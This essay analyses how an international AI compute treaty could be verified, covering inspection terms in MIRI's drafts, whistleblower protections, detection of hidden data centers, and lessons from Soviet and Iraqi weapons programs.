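The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. They strengthen the other three, because a state that wants to tamper with chips needs engineers, who could report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary site visits as deployable now, though they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues treat searches for hidden sites as a supplement to the six layers, since inspectors first need to know where to look.

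### A secure building for whistleblowers

An employee on a secret government project may have a camera over their desk and spyware on their phone. Encrypted websites and anonymous browsers do not protect someone whose device is compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employees talk to the verifier in person, in a building that the verifier guards near their workplace.

An employee who visited voluntarily would immediately become a suspect, so the agreement would require the state to send relevant employees regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. All visits would be the same length.

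Some visitors may have evidence without realizing it, so inside the building, employees could read the state's confidential declarations about their own work. A representative of each side would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. An engineer who worked on a training run in March and reads that it ended in February could tell the verifier that the declaration is false. The verifier could check a digital fingerprint of the file to make sure the state had not shown its employees a different version.

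To protect commercial and state secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what visitors may say. They could describe a violation and where to look for evidence, but could not hand over code or model weights. Baker and colleagues also want the state to be able to learn from its employees whether the verifier pressed them for secrets. This seems risky because an official allowed to ask about the verifier's questions can easily ask about the answers too. An independent observer in the building could watch for improper questions instead.

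The hardest part is working out whom to invite. Amazon's cloud division and TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, have around 100,000 employees each, far too many for all of them to visit regularly. If the state chooses the visitors, it can leave out everyone who knows about the violation. Suppose 40 of a developer's 2,000 technical staff work on a forbidden project. If the verifier picks 100 of the 2,000 at random to visit each quarter, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 will be among them in any given quarter, but no chance if the state has removed the 40 from the staff list.

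The verifier can compare the list with published papers and social media, and check whether the number of people in each role is normal. It can also test whether visitors know what their supposed jobs require. If the state sends impostors, each one is another person who could expose the deception. The verifier could invite everyone in some specialties. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, whose skills a state would probably need to defeat protections built into chips. The people who know about a hidden data center may include builders, electricity suppliers and accountants.

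OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 in 2023, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, but a project that relies on AI agents may need far fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train the AI agents that do their engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but it would need people to do so, and they could become whistleblowers.

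### Inspection terms in the draft treaties

MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors can visit an undeclared site because one country is suspicious of it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, does the same. Both texts borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997.

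| Term | MIRI's draft agreement | Companion treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | A council, by consensus | A majority of a 15-member council | Nobody, but three-quarters of the council can stop it within 12 hours |
| How soon must inspectors get in? | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Up to 108 hours after reaching the country |
| Is there a yearly limit? | 20 in each country | 20 in each country | No |
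| Does it protect whistleblowers? | Yes, and offers them asylum | Yes, and offers them asylum | No |

The consensus rule is a serious weakness in MIRI's draft. Its council would start with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues want decisions to reflect the power of those two governments, and the governments might never accept a stronger rule. But an inspection that the suspected country can block is not much of a deterrent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule because it puts the burden on countries that want to stop an inspection.

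Both drafts have the same whistleblower terms, which are broader than those in any of the national laws. They cover employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and officials who report in good faith, along with family members and close associates at risk. Contracts could not limit the right to report, and a country that mistreated a whistleblower would violate the treaty. The drafts do not require rewards, because governments might see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

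*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including MIRI's. Six contain challenge inspections and five contain whistleblower protections. Two, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, contain neither, and both would set the ban at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Larger violations are easier to see from outside, but a very large data center could be doing either permitted work or forbidden training, and an insider might be the only person willing to say which.

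### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can demand

The IAEA relies mainly on routine inspection. Its standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, INFCIRC/153, requires a week's notice for routine visits to most sites and 24 hours for sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. It also allows some visits without notice. Inspectors compare a site's records with the material they measure. In 1997 the IAEA added a Model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activity on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection.

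The protocol also gives countries a right to managed access, which lets them protect unrelated secrets as long as inspectors still get a credible answer to their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific about how to do this. During a challenge inspection, a country can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. A country that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

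An equivalent for AI might let inspectors count the chips in a covered rack and read a power meter while the screens stay off. If they needed to test a model, the owner could load it onto a computer that both sides guard, and inspectors would take away only a yes-or-no result. This should resolve most commercial worries, though the two sides would have to agree on the test in advance.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even though governments accused one another of violations. A request is a public accusation, and a country that makes one can expect a request in return. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its nearest equivalent, at two North Korean sites, and within weeks North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement should therefore include random visits on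 a day's notice, which need no accusation, and keep challenge inspections for cases with specific evidence.

Existing inspectorates are small. In the early 2020s, the IAEA had roughly 280 inspectors and spent about €150 million a year from its regular budget checking some 1,300 nuclear sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had around 500 staff and a budget of about €80 million. MIRI's draft would require far more people, because it gives inspectors continuous physical access until better technology is ready. Keeping two inspectors at a site around the clock takes about ten people. If countries moved all their AI chips into 300 sites, the agency would need 3,000 inspectors, more than ten times the IAEA's number. At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost €450 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of the data centers, but the agency would need many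 experts, who are scarce.

### Hidden sites and portable software

The nuclear comparison works best for large sites. Like a uranium enrichment plant, a large data center needs specialized equipment from a few suppliers. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Large sites also give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how visible sites of different sizes would be. The last column adds the time each site would need to perform 10^24 operations at 40% of maximum speed.

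| Size in H100s | Power | What outsiders might notice | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 10 months |

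In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate relies on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a state could hide a site deliberately, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

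A state could therefore exceed MIRI's limit at a site too small for satellites to identify. One training run there wouldn't produce superintelligence, since companies passed that scale long ago. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous. A state trying to overtake today's best models would need much more computing power, so it would be easier to catch.

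The comparison with nuclear inspections fails once inspectors are inside. Nuclear material leaves traces that are hard to remove. In 2003 Iran delayed the IAEA's sampling at a workshop in Tehran and refitted the building, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. After a forbidden training run, however, the chips look the same as before. The owner can copy the model onto a few drives, delete the logs and switch the chips to weather forecasting before inspectors arrive. Even 24 hours' notice is too long unless the verifier already has sensors or records that the owner cannot alter.

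MIRI's draft lets officials watch a suspected site and search people and vehicles leaving it during those 24 hours. That rule made sense for chemical weapons, but guards can't stop someone from sending a model over a network. Inspectors also can't find every copy of an existing model, so they have a much better chance of preventing forbidden training than of undoing it.

### Insiders from the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs

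The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspection system. It then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but knew little about the program's size. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program.

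With Pasechnik's information, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow for access, and their experts visited four institutes in January 1991. The hosts denied everything and kept the visitors out of some areas. At one institute, according to later accounts, a staff member told the British expert David Kelly that the institute was working with smallpox, but superiors then denied it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. That year Russia admitted the program and agreed to further visits, but the three countries never settled the terms for access to military sites.

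Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, yet it took about 15 years for a senior insider to reveal its scale. Most saw only their own part, believed the work was defensive or had no safe way to report it. A large staff therefore does not guarantee an early warning, and an AI agreement would need one sooner than 15 years.

Iraq allowed international inspections but misled the inspectors. During the 1980s, the IAEA regularly checked declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear complex while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission called UNSCOM gained much wider powers to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. By 1995, its inspectors had found that Iraq had imported tons more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. On July 1 of that year, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied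 putting them in weapons.

The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm, where they found boxes holding more than half a million pages of documents. Inspectors had used import records to force Iraq's first admission, and Kamel's defection led to the later disclosures.

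Another Iraqi informant shows why inspectors have to check such claims. Rafid al-Janabi, whom intelligence agencies called Curveball, told German officials that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the claim to the UN on February 5, 2003. Within days, UN inspectors visited the site al-Janabi had described and found no sign of the laboratories. The United States and its allies still invaded Iraq the following month, and al-Janabi later admitted that he had lied.

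Both MIRI texts would let a country respond to "credible evidence" of a serious violation with cyberattacks or military strikes, as a last resort. Except in an emergency, such a strike should require more evidence than one informant's word, and inspectors should first have visited the site or been refused entry.

### Military and classified projects

Governments will want to keep their military AI sites closed. Scher and colleagues write that foreign intelligence may fail at military facilities, so if these sites were completely exempt from inspection, a cheating state would know where to put its forbidden project.

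Exempting a small number of chips from inspection would not solve the problem. If an agreement let each country keep 1,000 H100s in secret, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in a month. A limit of 16 H100s would make the risk much smaller, but no modern military would consider that enough.

Nuclear treaties suggest a compromise. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. An AI inspector could likewise count a military site's chips and monitor their power use without learning what the site was for. This would limit how much a military could do in secret. The inspector would still need to distinguish forbidden training from, say, analyzing satellite photographs, which probably requires testing samples of the work on a guarded computer. If even this is unacceptable, MIRI's draft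 would require the country to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

National law can let a country refuse inspections that a treaty requires. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI law would let other countries claim the same right, and the largest military projects would then escape inspection. A narrower clause could let the president delay access to particular rooms while power metering and chip counts continue.

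### Countries that punish informants

A whistleblower in an authoritarian state risks more than losing a job. Hussein Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after he was promised a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days. Even in the United States, someone who told Chinese officials about a classified computing site could be prosecuted for espionage. Each country would therefore have to change its secrecy laws to allow reports to the verifier.

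Asylum helps only people who can leave, and often only if their families can too. MIRI's draft would provide travel documents and secure transport for them and their families. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States grant foreign informants S visas, which it already gives to some witnesses. A secret police force could still hold relatives hostage, and other countries might learn of it too late.

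One clause in MIRI's draft works against this protection by letting a researcher's home state oversee interviews, to guard against misconduct by the foreign interviewers. In Iraq, the presence of government minders made interviews much less useful. In 2002 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to question people privately and take them and their families abroad. But the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported in March 2003 that only 10 of the 38 people asked for private interviews had accepted on the inspectors' terms. An agreement should at least keep home-state officials out of the room, and it should make interviews compulsory for a randomly chosen group so that no one has to volunteer.

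These measures will still be least effective in countries whose governments are most willing to hurt people. There, the verifier should rely more on sensors, chip records and satellites, and insist on having them before it accepts the country's claims.

### Inspectors suspected of spying

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying, and it was partly right. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to listen in on Iraqi security forces. Many of UNSCOM's staff were on loan from governments. Later that year the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees.

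AI inspectors would arouse even more suspicion, because a stolen model or training method would be valuable immediately. Under both MIRI texts, each inspector needs the inspected country's approval. But a country can use this power to keep out the best inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced. A better rule would let each country reject a limited number of inspectors once a year, and none after an inspection has begun.

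Baker and colleagues see a trade-off between verification by a national office and by a neutral organization. Countries may trust a neutral organization more easily, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. As a compromise, a national office could hire citizens of neutral countries to conduct interviews. Escorts can also stay with inspectors at sites, as they did in US-Soviet arms control.

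MIRI's draft would require its technical body to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. This would let each government judge the evidence for itself, but a Chinese company's confidential records could end up with American intelligence, or the reverse. The body could instead share only its conclusions and evidence of violations, and keep the rest on computers that neither government can search alone.

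### When training needs less computing power

For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A limit on AI training compute goes out of date much faster. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 a little over four years from now. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then train it in three days instead of ten months.

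The decline can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computing power by a factor of about seven. New techniques also let developers spread training across many small sites, which are harder to find than a single large one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites should hold up better.

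The parties could keep lowering the limit, and the companion treaty would let the head of its agency lower it immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. But each reduction would bring more sites under inspection, and eventually the inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, so they want to ban research that makes training more efficient.

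Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent dangerous training indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models and give countries time to build defenses before others catch up. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses can ever be enough against superintelligence. More time is useful on either view, and even an imperfect research ban could provide it. If the ban halved the pace of improvement, the four years would become more than eight.
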